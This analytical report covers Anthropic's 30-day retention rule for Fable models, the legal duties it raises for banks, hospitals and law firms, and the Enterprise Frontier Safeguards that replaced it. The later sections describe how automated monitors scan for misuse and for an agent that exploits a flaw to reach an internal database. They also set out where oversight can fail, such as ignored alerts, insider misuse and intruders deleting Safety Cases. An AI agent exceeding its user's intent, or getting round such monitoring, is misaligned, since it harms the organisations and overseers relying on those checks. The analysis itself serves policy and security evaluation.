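Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, described Nadella's essay as part of a wider revolt among executives and investors. Nolan did not connect the essay with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The warnings were about AI suppliers in general and named OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Nadella proposed that companies keep ownership of their data, build private cloud environments where models can learn from their work, and add a layer of software that lets them switch between suppliers. Nolan pointed out that Microsoft sells both the cloud environments and the software. Microsoft's own Copilot assistant for office work, which can access a company's email, files and chats, has raised similar fears. The Next Web cited a 2024 survey in which roughly half of the data chiefs questioned had paused or restricted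 Copilot because of them.

But Microsoft had competing interests, since it had invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 to its own customers. Its reported decision in June to keep Fable from its employees also suggests that people inside Microsoft took the risk to confidential data seriously before Nadella argued the point publicly.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, had made a harsher version of the case on CNBC earlier in July, saying that AI companies were quietly extracting the data and processes that make a business valuable and that corporate customers were privately "livid". Palantir then published a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty", in which it told companies that "data retention is your treasure", meaning that a customer should keep its own data, almost the opposite of Anthropic's rule.

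Palantir sells a platform, also called Foundry but unrelated to Microsoft's, that it promotes as a way to use any model without exposing such knowledge. Karp therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, and the customers said to be livid were anonymous. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed Karp's argument on a podcast but added no new evidence. He called Karp "exactly right" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed a duopoly that left companies with too little control over their own data.

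These interests are a reason to ask for proof but not to dismiss the point, because a company that sells protection against a risk may well understand that risk better than its customers do. But in Nolan's account, none of the three executives and investors gave an example of a supplier using a particular customer's knowledge against that customer.

By September, some large companies doing sensitive work had begun to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or stop their use of the models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. The article named Palantir, the chip maker Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and described rising "paranoia" that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from customers' intellectual property. Tom's Hardware traced the problem to Anthropic's policy change in June.

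This is much better evidence than the closing paragraphs of the Journal's article that the rule mattered to technology companies, because it names companies and describes what they did. But two of the three stood to gain from customers' doubts about Anthropic. Palantir was selling an alternative, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had led the open letter supporting open-weight models, which companies can run on Nvidia's chips. Booz Allen, which does a lot of work for the US government, had less obvious reasons to exaggerate.

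## Banks, hospitals and law firms: legal duties that a stored copy affects

Technology companies such as Nvidia were mainly protecting their own secrets, but banks, hospitals and law firms also keep other people's confidential information, and the law regulates who may hold it. Many of their legal duties apply as soon as someone stores the information. If a thief takes a supplier's copy of a patient's record, the hospital generally has to tell the patient, even if nobody at the supplier opened the file.

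Anthropic's standard contracts offer limited help in such a case. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to tell a customer about a breach involving personal data within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. The *Commercial Terms of Service* require it to warn the customer, where the law allows, that a court or authority has demanded confidential material, and to cooperate if the customer tries to block or narrow the demand. But the same terms limit Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude claims for lost business, with no exception for leaks. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. These clauses mattered less under zero data retention (ZDR).

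### Whether the rule overrode existing contracts

Section F of Anthropic's terms supersedes zero-data-retention commitments only for the customer's use of Covered Models. Forrester wrote in June that the 30-day rule "overrides existing zero-retention agreements", but its statement that using a Mythos-class model voids such an agreement "for that traffic" is more precise.

Anthropic attached a condition to a new product and left the old arrangements in place, so a customer that did nothing on 9 June kept ZDR on Opus, Sonnet and Haiku but could not use Fable. For a company that had expected ZDR on every new Claude model, the practical effect was close to what Forrester described.

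Whether a company was entitled to zero data retention (ZDR) for Fable depends on its contract, and those contracts are not public. If the contract promised ZDR only for certain other models, the 30-day rule did not break that promise. If it promised ZDR for Anthropic's services in general, the company could argue that the promise covered Fable too. Even if that argument succeeded, it might only have prevented Anthropic from storing the company's Fable prompts, and Anthropic could have responded by not selling it Fable.

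Anthropic avoided most of this argument by requiring an administrator to accept Section F before a customer could use Fable. Its standard terms require anyone who accepts them for a company to have the legal authority to do so, but the administrator may be an engineer without that authority. A bank or hospital would therefore want its lawyers to decide who can change that setting.

A customer that accepted Section F probably also gave up the right to have confidential information deleted early. Under the standard terms, each party must destroy the other's confidential information promptly on request, with exceptions only for legal duties and backup copies. A law firm that pasted in the wrong document could use that clause to ask for early deletion. Section F presumably takes precedence for Fable, because Anthropic's product-specific terms prevail in a conflict. Anthropic could then refuse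 to delete the document before the 30 days were over.

Forrester also warned that a company that had never bought Fable could have its documents sent to a model it had never assessed, because any of its software suppliers could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. It advised companies to move suppliers that use Fable into a different risk tier and to require new suppliers to disclose which models they use and where the data goes. Otherwise, a bank with its own ZDR agreement could find that Anthropic was storing its text because a supplier had chosen to use Fable.

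### Banks: supplier oversight and inside information

Under 2023 joint guidance from US bank regulators, a bank remains responsible for work it gives to a supplier and has to examine the supplier beforehand and monitor it afterwards. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to specify where the supplier processes and stores data. Neither the guidance nor the act prohibits a supplier from keeping a copy for 30 days, but the bank has to assess the copy, document it and be ready to explain it to an examiner.

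US rules require securities brokers to keep their business communications for years, so a bank may well want a log of what its staff asked Claude. It is more likely to object to a second log that it does not control.

Suppose an investment banker uses Fable to compare drafts of an unannounced takeover agreement. Securities law does not forbid a supplier from storing the drafts, but the bank has to guard against leaks and insider trading. If a classifier flags the conversation and one of Anthropic's reviewers opens it, another person outside the bank knows about the deal. In Europe, the bank may have to add that person to its list of people with inside information, which it cannot do unless Anthropic tells it that the reviewer opened the conversation. CX Today noted in September that it matters who reviews flagged activity when regulations or internal policies restrict access to non-public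 information.

Findings from government bank examinations are even more sensitive. They belong to the regulator, and a US bank may share them with a supplier only under certain conditions. The bank would have to check those conditions even under zero data retention, because the supplier still receives the text. A stored copy makes it harder to show that the bank shared only what it needed to.

No bank appears to have announced that it refused Fable 5 because of the rule. In September, Anthropic said that many of the companies it had worked with, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention, and large US banks helped it design the replacement. Anthropic's statement is good evidence of a problem, since the company had no reason to exaggerate it, but it does not show how many banks refused the model.

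JPMorganChase's better-known decision to block its Hong Kong employees from using Claude had a different cause. American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* attributed it to licensing and terms of service. Goldman Sachs had taken a similar step in April, two months before the 30-day rule existed.

### Hospitals: the agreement on patient data

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, an outside company can handle patient data for a hospital if it signs a business associate agreement (BAA). This contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. HIPAA sets no maximum storage period, so keeping a copy for 30 days under a BAA is lawful in principle. Sending a patient's record to an AI supplier without a BAA is generally a violation, even if the supplier deletes the record immediately.

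For a hospital, the main legal question was which ways of using Fable were covered by Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA). The table shows the main options in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. Anthropic calls accounts it has set up for patient data "HIPAA-ready".

| How the hospital uses Claude | Covered by the BAA | Fable available |
|---|---|---|
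| HIPAA-ready API, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary API, ZDR | Yes | No |
| Ordinary API, standard retention | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, standard retention, without the HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

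Hospitals could therefore use Fable with patient data if they accepted the stored copy. Those that had chosen ZDR on the ordinary API had to move to a HIPAA-ready account, because Anthropic does not allow HIPAA readiness and ZDR in the same API organisation. A hospital that wants both must run two accounts and make sure its staff use the right one.

For a time, programmers had a worse problem, because the business associate agreement (BAA) covered Claude Code only with zero data retention, which ruled out Fable. *Is Claude HIPAA Compliant*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Anthropic's earlier confirmation that no configuration gave BAA-covered access to Covered Models in Claude Code or in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks. A developer could use Fable to repair a hospital's billing system, but not with real patient records in the test data. Anthropic has since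 added a HIPAA configuration that covers the local versions of both tools.

The riskiest options are those where Fable works but the BAA does not apply. An employee who sees the model in the menu may assume that the hospital's agreement covers it. Anthropic tells customers not to submit patient data through these options but leaves enforcement to them. Its BAA also does not cover Claude bought through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, so a hospital that buys it there has to ask the provider about coverage.

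Lutkus called the difference between 30-day storage and none "critically important" for anyone bound by HIPAA. That is a fair description of the risk, since a hospital has one more copy to protect, but HIPAA did not rule out Fable. The risk may also be greater for some departments than for others. An infectious-disease laboratory, for example, might have more requests flagged, and so kept past 30 days, than a billing office.

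### Law firms: confidentiality

Lawyers have a professional duty to keep client information confidential. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* compares AI with email and cloud storage, which American bar associations worried about at first but eventually accepted, as long as lawyers took reasonable care in choosing and supervising the supplier. In 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the existing duties to generative AI and did not prohibit its use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it also advises lawyers to consider whether a matter is sensitive enough to need zero data retention (ZDR), which Fable did not offer.

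Others wanted a stricter standard. Clio, which sells software to law firms, wrote that lawyers must ensure that suppliers' platforms "aren't retaining client information". Taken literally, that would also rule out the cloud services where many firms keep their files. Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) argued in August that ZDR should be a requirement for any AI system that handles client work. The ABA's opinion, as Anthropic summarises it, does not go that far. Lutkus relied on a less demanding duty, the ABA's rule that lawyers must understand the risks of the technology they use. Under that rule, a lawyer who uses Fable for privileged work has to know that Anthropic keeps a copy.

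Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, let its customers decide whether to use Fable 5. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026), last updated on the day Fable 5 launched, placed the model in a new category, separate from the core service. Administrators could control access to it in their settings. Harvey warned them that the model came without zero data retention (ZDR) or HIPAA compliance, that people might review some of the text, and that the data would be processed and stored in the United States. A firm could then avoid using Fable on work for clients who objected, but it still had to find out which clients those were. Anthropic's later temporary exemption allows some products built on Claude to offer ZDR to their own eligible customers, but it is not known whether it covered Harvey's.

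### Law firms: privilege

Attorney-client privilege is a separate protection that lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even to a court. The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Disclosing a document to outsiders can destroy either protection, so lawyers asked whether giving text to an AI supplier counts as disclosure.

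The ruling that worried law firms most was *United States v. Heppner*, from a federal court in New York in February 2026. A criminal defendant had used a consumer version of Claude for legal research, and the court held that the material was not protected. *Protecting privilege and confidentiality when using AI tools*, a note by the law firm BCLP, lists the court's three grounds: the material was not a communication between client and lawyer, no lawyer had directed the research, and the platform's privacy policy reserved the right to share user data with third parties.

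The privacy-policy ground could matter for Fable, because a company that keeps text for 30 days may have to hand it over. But a federal court in Michigan reached a seemingly opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on the same day as the New York court, and a magistrate judge in Colorado took a similar approach to the Michigan court in *Morgan v. V2X* in March. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* urges courts not to treat a supplier's internal storage as disclosure to an opponent, noting that email and cloud companies commonly reserve similar rights. It also expects many disputes to depend on the stored chat log, and cites the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI as an example of a court overriding a supplier's deletion schedule.

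Anthropic concludes that sharing text with a supplier bound to confidentiality does not waive either protection, but acknowledges that no appeal court has confirmed this. The three rulings predate Fable 5, so none covers the 30-day rule.

*Morgan* may be a problem for Fable, although Anthropic cites it as support. The judge approved wording for a protective order, which controls how the parties in a lawsuit handle each other's confidential documents. The parties could upload documents to an AI tool if the supplier's contract barred it from training on, retaining or disclosing the data beyond what was necessary to provide the service. Anthropic could argue that it cannot responsibly provide Fable without monitoring. The opposing party could reply that the service is answering prompts, and that Anthropic does this on Opus without keeping the prompts. A law firm bound by such an order would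 be wise to get agreement from the court or the opposing party before using Fable on the documents.

Text that was never privileged is easier for an opponent to get. Williams Mullen, another law firm, notes that parties in a lawsuit may be able to demand AI chat logs if they are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. The company that wrote the prompts may have its own copy, but with Fable an opponent can also seek the copy that Anthropic keeps for 30 days.

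Some types of legal work are also likely to trigger more reviews by Anthropic's staff, according to Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero*. For example, a defence lawyer in a hacking case may have to paste in the alleged attack code. Anthropic says two people must approve a review of "regulated data categories", but it does not say whether these include privileged documents.

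### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats storing personal data as a form of processing, so a company needs a legal basis for a stored copy even if nobody opens it. The law's data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, but doesn't set a number of days.

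The GDPR also distinguishes the processor from the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that the controller is mainly responsible for complying with the law and that the processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Anthropic's contract makes the customer the controller and Anthropic the processor.

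CX Today wrote in September that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy frameworks. That claim is too broad, and CX Today cited no legal provision, lawyer or ruling to support it. The GDPR protects information about people, so it doesn't cover a bank's trading strategy unless the text also identifies someone. Automatic deletion after 30 days is the kind of limit that the GDPR's storage limitation principle calls for. If 30-day storage were unlawful in itself, European companies on Anthropic's standard API terms would have been breaking the law before Fable existed.

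A narrower objection, to keeping the text after the work is done, is more convincing. An insurer that uses Claude to summarise claims needs Anthropic to have the text only until the summary arrives. Anthropic keeps it for a further 30 days to detect misuse, so the insurer would have to justify storing every claimant's details for that purpose. Detecting misuse is a legitimate aim, but without figures from Anthropic the insurer would struggle to show that it takes 30 days rather than seven, or that Anthropic has to keep the text at all.

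Anthropic may also be more than a processor when it monitors for misuse. Under its contract, processing includes maintaining the security and integrity of the service, which could cover monitoring. But Anthropic decided that the monitoring was necessary and set the retention period. According to Harvey, Anthropic may also use review results to improve its safety systems. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use, even if it is called a processor in the contract. As a controller, Anthropic would need its own legal basis and would have duties directly to the people whose data is in the prompts. It could answer that the customer gave it an instruction by accepting Section F.

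Regulators have not settled this question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, acknowledged in its consultation *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that dividing responsibility between companies is harder in generative AI than in simpler cases. The consultation does not address Anthropic's rule.

The GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data, one of its "special categories". Anthropic's standard data processing contract lists the special categories it covers as "None". A European hospital on those terms would need to resolve this before sending patient records to any Claude model, even if Anthropic didn't store them.

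Keeping flagged text for two years is harder to defend under the GDPR than keeping ordinary prompts for 30 days. If a claimant asks an insurer to erase their data, the insurer normally has a month to act, and by then Anthropic will usually have deleted an ordinary prompt. But if a classifier has flagged the conversation by mistake, Anthropic could still hold the claimant's details long after the deadline, and the insurer might not know.

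No data protection authority appears to have published a decision on the 30-day rule. If one examines the rule, it may well question a customer first, because the customer, as controller, has to show that it complied with the GDPR. The GDPR requires the controller to assess the impact of a use of personal data beforehand if that use is likely to carry a high risk, and Anthropic's contract obliges Anthropic to help. A company that turned on retention for Fable without a required assessment could be in breach even if a regulator later found nothing wrong with the 30-day period.

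## Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: monitoring data held by the customer

Many of the objections from banks and law firms were about who holds the stored copy and who may read it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's replacement for the 30-day rule, customers can keep the copy in their own cloud storage and have their own staff review any alerts. Automated systems still scan the text.

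### From the August reports to the November beta

News of the change leaked in August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previewed it on CNBC late that month. On 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 went on general sale, Anthropic announced EFS and promised to introduce it in phases starting later in the autumn. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which this report calls interim ZDR.

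News outlets disagreed about the size of the concession. CX Today presented it as a retreat under pressure and wrote in its headline that Anthropic "drops" the retention requirement. The Stack pointed out that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. The Stack's description is more accurate, because Anthropic dropped the requirement only for customers with interim ZDR, and only for a limited time. Under EFS, Anthropic no longer holds the data but still monitors it. The 30-day rule stayed in force for everyone else.

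Anthropic opened the public beta around 23 November, when Bonifacic reported it. However, only organisations that Anthropic considers eligible receive instructions for getting started.

### Whom Anthropic consulted

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, in fields including finance, healthcare, telecoms, law and the public sector. It says it spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. It also named Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa.

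One of the groups was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. According to a statement in the announcement, presumably from the ARC, eight of its members worked with Anthropic on what banks like these would need. They discussed who holds the data and the keys, what data automated systems can review, and when, if ever, a person may look at it.

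By Anthropic's account, these companies generally accepted the safety argument for keeping data. Many already monitored their own staff for insider risk and wanted help monitoring AI agents the same way, though they worried whether Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulatory standards. They also did not want another supplier to hold their data, because they would have to notify all their customers and update contracts. If a flagged conversation needed human review, they wanted their own employees to do it. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and these companies already had staff trained and cleared to read them.

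Anthropic chose whom to consult and which statements to publish, so the announcement is better evidence of what large companies wanted than of what customers in general wanted. A bank has a security department that can receive alerts and a cloud account it already audits, but a ten-person law firm with the same duty of confidentiality may have neither.

Customers could not yet use the system in September, so their published statements endorsed a planned system. Help Net Security quoted Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, who said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". A firm with regulated client work gave a more informative statement, saying the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. That suggests the objections had prevented some real use of the models.

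### Interim ZDR

Under interim ZDR, Fable works much as older Claude models do under ordinary ZDR. Anthropic says the permission affects only data storage and review. Real-time classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can still act against accounts that break its usage policy.

Customers may use interim ZDR only for their own internal business applications. A bank, for example, could use it to check its own contracts. But a firm that sells help-desk software to other businesses could not safely assume that it covers replies to those businesses' shoppers, unless the firm had agreed separate terms with Anthropic. The option now covers Fable 5.2 as well as the two earlier versions, but Anthropic does not offer it for the Mythos models.

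Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can use a form to ask to be considered. Anthropic also decides who qualifies on Amazon Bedrock. In its data retention guide, AWS tells customers who want zero retention for a Claude model to contact their Anthropic representative. A company that chose Bedrock to deal only with Amazon therefore still has to apply to Anthropic.

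Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the permission, including in response to misuse. It gave no end date and described the arrangement as a transition to EFS, but AWS and GitHub offered it only until 31 December.

### How EFS handles a request

Suppose a bank with access to EFS uses Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API to review loan agreements, and has turned on all the available options. The process then goes roughly as follows:

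1. The bank prepares storage in its own cloud account. It sets the access policies, turns on audit logging and encrypts the data with its own keys.
2. An employee sends Fable a loan agreement. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check the request, and Fable answers.
3. The prompt and output go to the bank's storage. Anthropic calls this material "Sealed Safety Data".
4. Automated systems read a rolling window of the bank's traffic and look for patterns across requests.
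5. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case.
6. The bank's security staff collect the Safety Case and investigate.

According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the text has moved to the customer's storage. Under that wording, Anthropic's systems could still hold the text, perhaps very briefly, before passing it on. The bank is also protected only once its setup takes effect, so it should confirm that this has happened before sending real loan agreements.

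The automated systems look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen a key. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic did not give the length of the rolling window in its September announcement. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Some minimum period seems likely, because if a bank could delete everything after three days, the systems would have only three days of traffic to compare.

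A Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. Pogorelec reports that security teams can retrieve it from their cloud storage or through an API, and pass it to the software that collects alerts from their other tools. Leaving out the text makes sense, because a large company's alerts may reach many analysts who should not read a loan agreement. But a reviewer cannot tell from the Safety Case alone whether anything bad happened, and presumably has to find the conversations in the bank's storage or logs.

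On the provider's side, only automated systems can read the conversation text, not staff at Anthropic or the cloud companies. Nobody may use the text to train models or classifiers. The ban on training classifiers goes further than Anthropic's June promise, which covered only training new Claude models.

### Optional parts and costs

The customer can choose among storage in its own cloud account, customer-managed encryption keys, and fully automated review, so two companies using EFS may have quite different protection. A company that chooses only automated review excludes Anthropic's human reviewers, but Anthropic presumably still holds its text for 30 days. Only customer-owned storage takes the copy out of Anthropic's possession. Anthropic calls that arrangement "EFS ZDR" and has renamed the older one "Legacy ZDR".

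According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer cannot remove or replace an encryption key after attaching it, and the key protects only data written after it takes effect. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. If someone deletes the key, Anthropic cannot recover the data, so the customer has to guard against accidental deletion.

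Anthropic says that none of the three options changes the model's behaviour, price or usage limits. However, under EFS ZDR the API refuses new batch processing jobs, and Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers does not run sessions. A customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which make a model answer in a fixed data format, on Covered Models. A bank whose software expects every loan summary in the same format would have to rewrite that software or do without the key.

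EFS is stricter than Legacy ZDR on batches, since Legacy ZDR customers could still send a batch on an older model if they accepted 29 days of storage. However, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that EFS ZDR does not cover, such as file uploads and code execution on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic stores an uploaded client file even if the company has EFS, so the company has to restrict the use of these features itself.

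Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and writing the data, and for moving it out of the provider's network (egress). Storage should not cost much, because text takes up little space. Ten billion tokens (word fragments) take up roughly 40 gigabytes. A company will probably spend far more on staff to investigate Safety Cases than on storage.

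### Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

Anthropic's automated systems do the monitoring on its own platform. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that all data stays in that company's environment. A bank that uses Bedrock therefore does not have to give any Anthropic system access to its loan agreements.

Google Cloud customers have to check which version they have. On the Google-managed version, Google is the data processor. Anthropic also runs its own version on Google Cloud, where Anthropic is the processor and its usual retention policy applies. A contract that lists Google as the only processor would fit only the Google-managed version.

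The timetable on Bedrock is less clear. AWS says on its abuse-detection page that once interim ZDR ends, it will keep Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, even for EFS-eligible customers. It says the programme "plans to enable" customer-managed keys and storage in the customer's own bucket, a container for files in its cloud account. The page still lists only Fable 5 and 5.1, so it may predate the beta, which Pogorelec says includes Bedrock. But a company that expects to hold its own copy on Bedrock in January should confirm with AWS that it can.

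Pogorelec's list of supported platforms omits Microsoft Foundry. It also omits Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic had promised to support in September. The storage options were Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage, but not Azure storage, which Anthropic had mentioned at the same time.

### The four arrangements compared

The table covers ordinary text that no classifier has flagged. The ordinary ZDR column applies to older models such as Opus 4.8, and the other three columns apply to Fable. The EFS column describes a customer that has turned on both its own storage and fully automated review.

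| | Ordinary ZDR | 30-day rule | Interim ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stored copy exist? | No | Yes, normally for 30 days | No | Yes |
| Who holds it? | Nobody | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's platform | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who can read it? | Nobody, as there is no copy | Automated systems, and approved human reviewers in some cases | Nobody, as there is no copy | Automated systems, and people the customer authorises |
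| What monitoring across requests is possible? | Very little, since only classifier results remain | Comparison of the full text over 30 days, and between accounts | Very little, as under ordinary ZDR | Comparison of the full text over a rolling window of the customer's traffic |

The third row concerns only the stored copy. Under all four arrangements, automated systems still process each prompt as it arrives.

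### Whether EFS gives the privacy of ZDR

Anthropic says EFS "combines the privacy of zero data retention" with safeguards for detecting misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it in much the same way. Whether this is true depends on what a company wanted from zero data retention.

If the bank wanted no supplier to keep its text, EFS with customer-owned storage gives it most of what it wanted. Someone who breaks into Anthropic's systems will not find a month of the bank's loan agreements, and a court order to preserve Anthropic's records will not normally cover them. The bank does not have to ask its clients to accept Anthropic as another company that stores their data. It can also cut off access, check its own audit log, and delete the text when its legal duties allow.

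EFS does not suit a company that wants no copy to exist anywhere. Anthropic's definition makes this fairly clear, since under EFS ZDR "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic". ZDR used to mean that nothing remained after the response. A firm that has promised its clients that nobody will keep their messages would break that promise under EFS, as it would under the 30-day rule, although under EFS the copy would be in the firm's own account.

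The copy also creates risks that the company did not have under ZDR. A misconfigured storage setting could expose it, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. A bank that already has to keep records of its communications may take on little extra risk, but a design company that had kept no central log of its prompts would be gathering its most sensitive work in one place, which would help an intruder.

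Automated reading is a smaller concern for most customers, but it will matter to some. When automated systems search a law firm's prompts for signs of misuse, they process the text for a purpose other than the client's legal work. Anthropic says no person on its side reads the text, and the Safety Case does not include it, so the risk to confidentiality seems low. But if a client has prohibited any processing beyond the legal work itself, the firm would still need that client's permission.

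On Anthropic's own platform, the automated systems presumably also have to move text out of the customer's storage to analyse it, which would explain why Anthropic lists egress among the charges. If so, the bank holds the text but cannot keep it entirely inside its own account while the monitoring runs. Bedrock and the Google-managed version come closer to keeping it there.

EFS is probably better than ordinary ZDR for a large company that wants to know when someone has stolen its keys or an agent has misbehaved, because it provides alerts the company never had before. It is a weaker offer for a small company with no security team, since ZDR required almost no work and EFS requires someone to run the storage and respond to the alerts.

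### What Anthropic loses by leaving review to customers

Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic employee can open a flagged conversation and decide what to do. With EFS, the alert goes instead to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", in Anthropic's words. Anthropic's announcement set no deadline for that review and did not require customers to report the result.

The customer will often be the better reviewer. Suppose an agent at a telecoms company scans 200 of the company's servers for weaknesses over a weekend. Anthropic's reviewer would see what looks like an attack and have to guess whether the company had approved it. The company's security team could check its schedule of tests and close the case in minutes. If someone had used a stolen key, the team could also cancel it and look for damage on the company's network, which Anthropic cannot do.

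Customers are less reliable monitors when the misuse comes from inside their own organisation. An employee who uses Fable to prepare an attack on a competitor might work in the department that receives the alerts, or a manager might prefer not to find out. Anthropic vets the companies it accepts, but not everyone who works there.

A customer may also not review an alert. Security teams already handle many alerts, and a Safety Case that contains no text may seem easy to postpone. The harm from a stolen key often falls on other organisations, as in the cases Anthropic described in September, so others may have more to lose than the customer if the alert is ignored.

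An intruder who takes over a company's cloud account, and not just its API key, is a harder problem. That account may hold both the stored prompts and the Safety Cases, so the intruder could delete them or read the alerts to learn what the monitoring had detected. The intruder could not reach a copy held by Anthropic. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the data in a separate account with different administrators, as security teams commonly do with other logs.

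The parts of an attack that spans several companies also become harder to connect. Anthropic's systems could perhaps compare signals from different companies without combining their text, but Amazon runs the checks on Bedrock, and Google runs them on the version it manages.

The ban on using the text to train classifiers is a privacy protection that customers asked for, but it could leave them with more false alarms. When a reviewer at Anthropic clears a false alarm, the company can use that case to improve the system. If a bank clears it instead, Anthropic may never learn that its system made a mistake unless the bank reports it.

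Under interim ZDR, or when a customer stays on Opus, nobody compares the full text of requests over time. If a bank would realistically have refused the 30-day rule and used a model without such monitoring, EFS adds safety even when the bank reviews its alerts slowly.

### Powers that Anthropic keeps

Wherever the stored copy is held, Anthropic still decides which models are Covered Models, which customers qualify for the exceptions, and what its real-time classifiers block.

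Anthropic's documentation also keeps the two-year exception for flagged text, which clearly applies to Legacy ZDR. The exception is harder to reconcile with Pogorelec's account of EFS, in which neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies keep copies after the transfer. A real-time classifier could flag a request before the text reaches the customer's storage, so a cautious customer would ask for a written answer on whether the exception applies in that case.

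A customer's encryption key also doesn't control all of the stored data. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company in rare cases preserves specific content beyond the usual period, for instance when a safety review has confirmed that it is severely harmful and it is still needed for an investigation. Anthropic then re-encrypts that content outside the customer's key, so disabling the key makes only the rest of the stored data unreadable. An automated system can start this process before a person has looked at the text.

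This power matters most to a company that adds its own key but leaves the stored data with Anthropic. If the customer owns the storage, Anthropic should have much less data to preserve.

Anthropic provides customers with a feed of records, called Access Transparency, that shows when someone at Anthropic has viewed their prompts or outputs, or when Anthropic has preserved them. For a company that gets its encryption keys through EFS, the feed turns on when the company attaches its first key. Each record identifies the message, the team at Anthropic and one of four standard reasons, such as a safety review or a child-safety report, but not the individual employee. A record can take two business days to appear, so customers will usually learn of an access after it has happened.

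The feed does not record automated reading, so an empty feed means that no person at Anthropic has viewed the covered text, though automated systems may have processed it. Customers can use the feed to check a promise of no human review, and Anthropic also offers a signed log, still in beta, for verifying the records independently. The feed covers the direct API, Claude Code used with an API key, and Claude Platform on AWS. It does not cover Foundry, Bedrock, the Google-managed version or the chat seats on the Enterprise plan.

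### The position in December 2026

Thirty-day data retention remains the default for all six Fable and Mythos models. A company that had ZDR before June and has not received an exception must still choose between accepting this retention and using an older model.

The exceptions for Fable are interim ZDR and EFS, and both require Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says EFS is for organisations "whose privacy or regulatory obligations make Anthropic-held data retention difficult". Many small clinics and law firms would fit that description. But Anthropic warns on the application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that completing the form does not guarantee access, and the customers it has publicly named are mostly large.

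## What other suppliers offered, and whether customers switched

A company that would not accept the 30-day rule could stay with an older Claude model, move its work to OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The table compares the storage terms in the suppliers' documentation. Google's developer API terms date from May 2026, and its other terms and OpenAI's date from late November.

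| Option | What the supplier stored by default | Who could get ZDR | Who at the supplier could read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models, direct API | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Customers Anthropic approved | Anthropic staff, if Anthropic kept the text |
| OpenAI API | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approved | Under ZDR, normally nobody |
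| Gemini on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement, who also had to turn off some features | Authorised Google staff, except for customers with a master agreement |
| Gemini developer API | All prompts and outputs, 55 days | Projects Google approved | Authorised Google staff |
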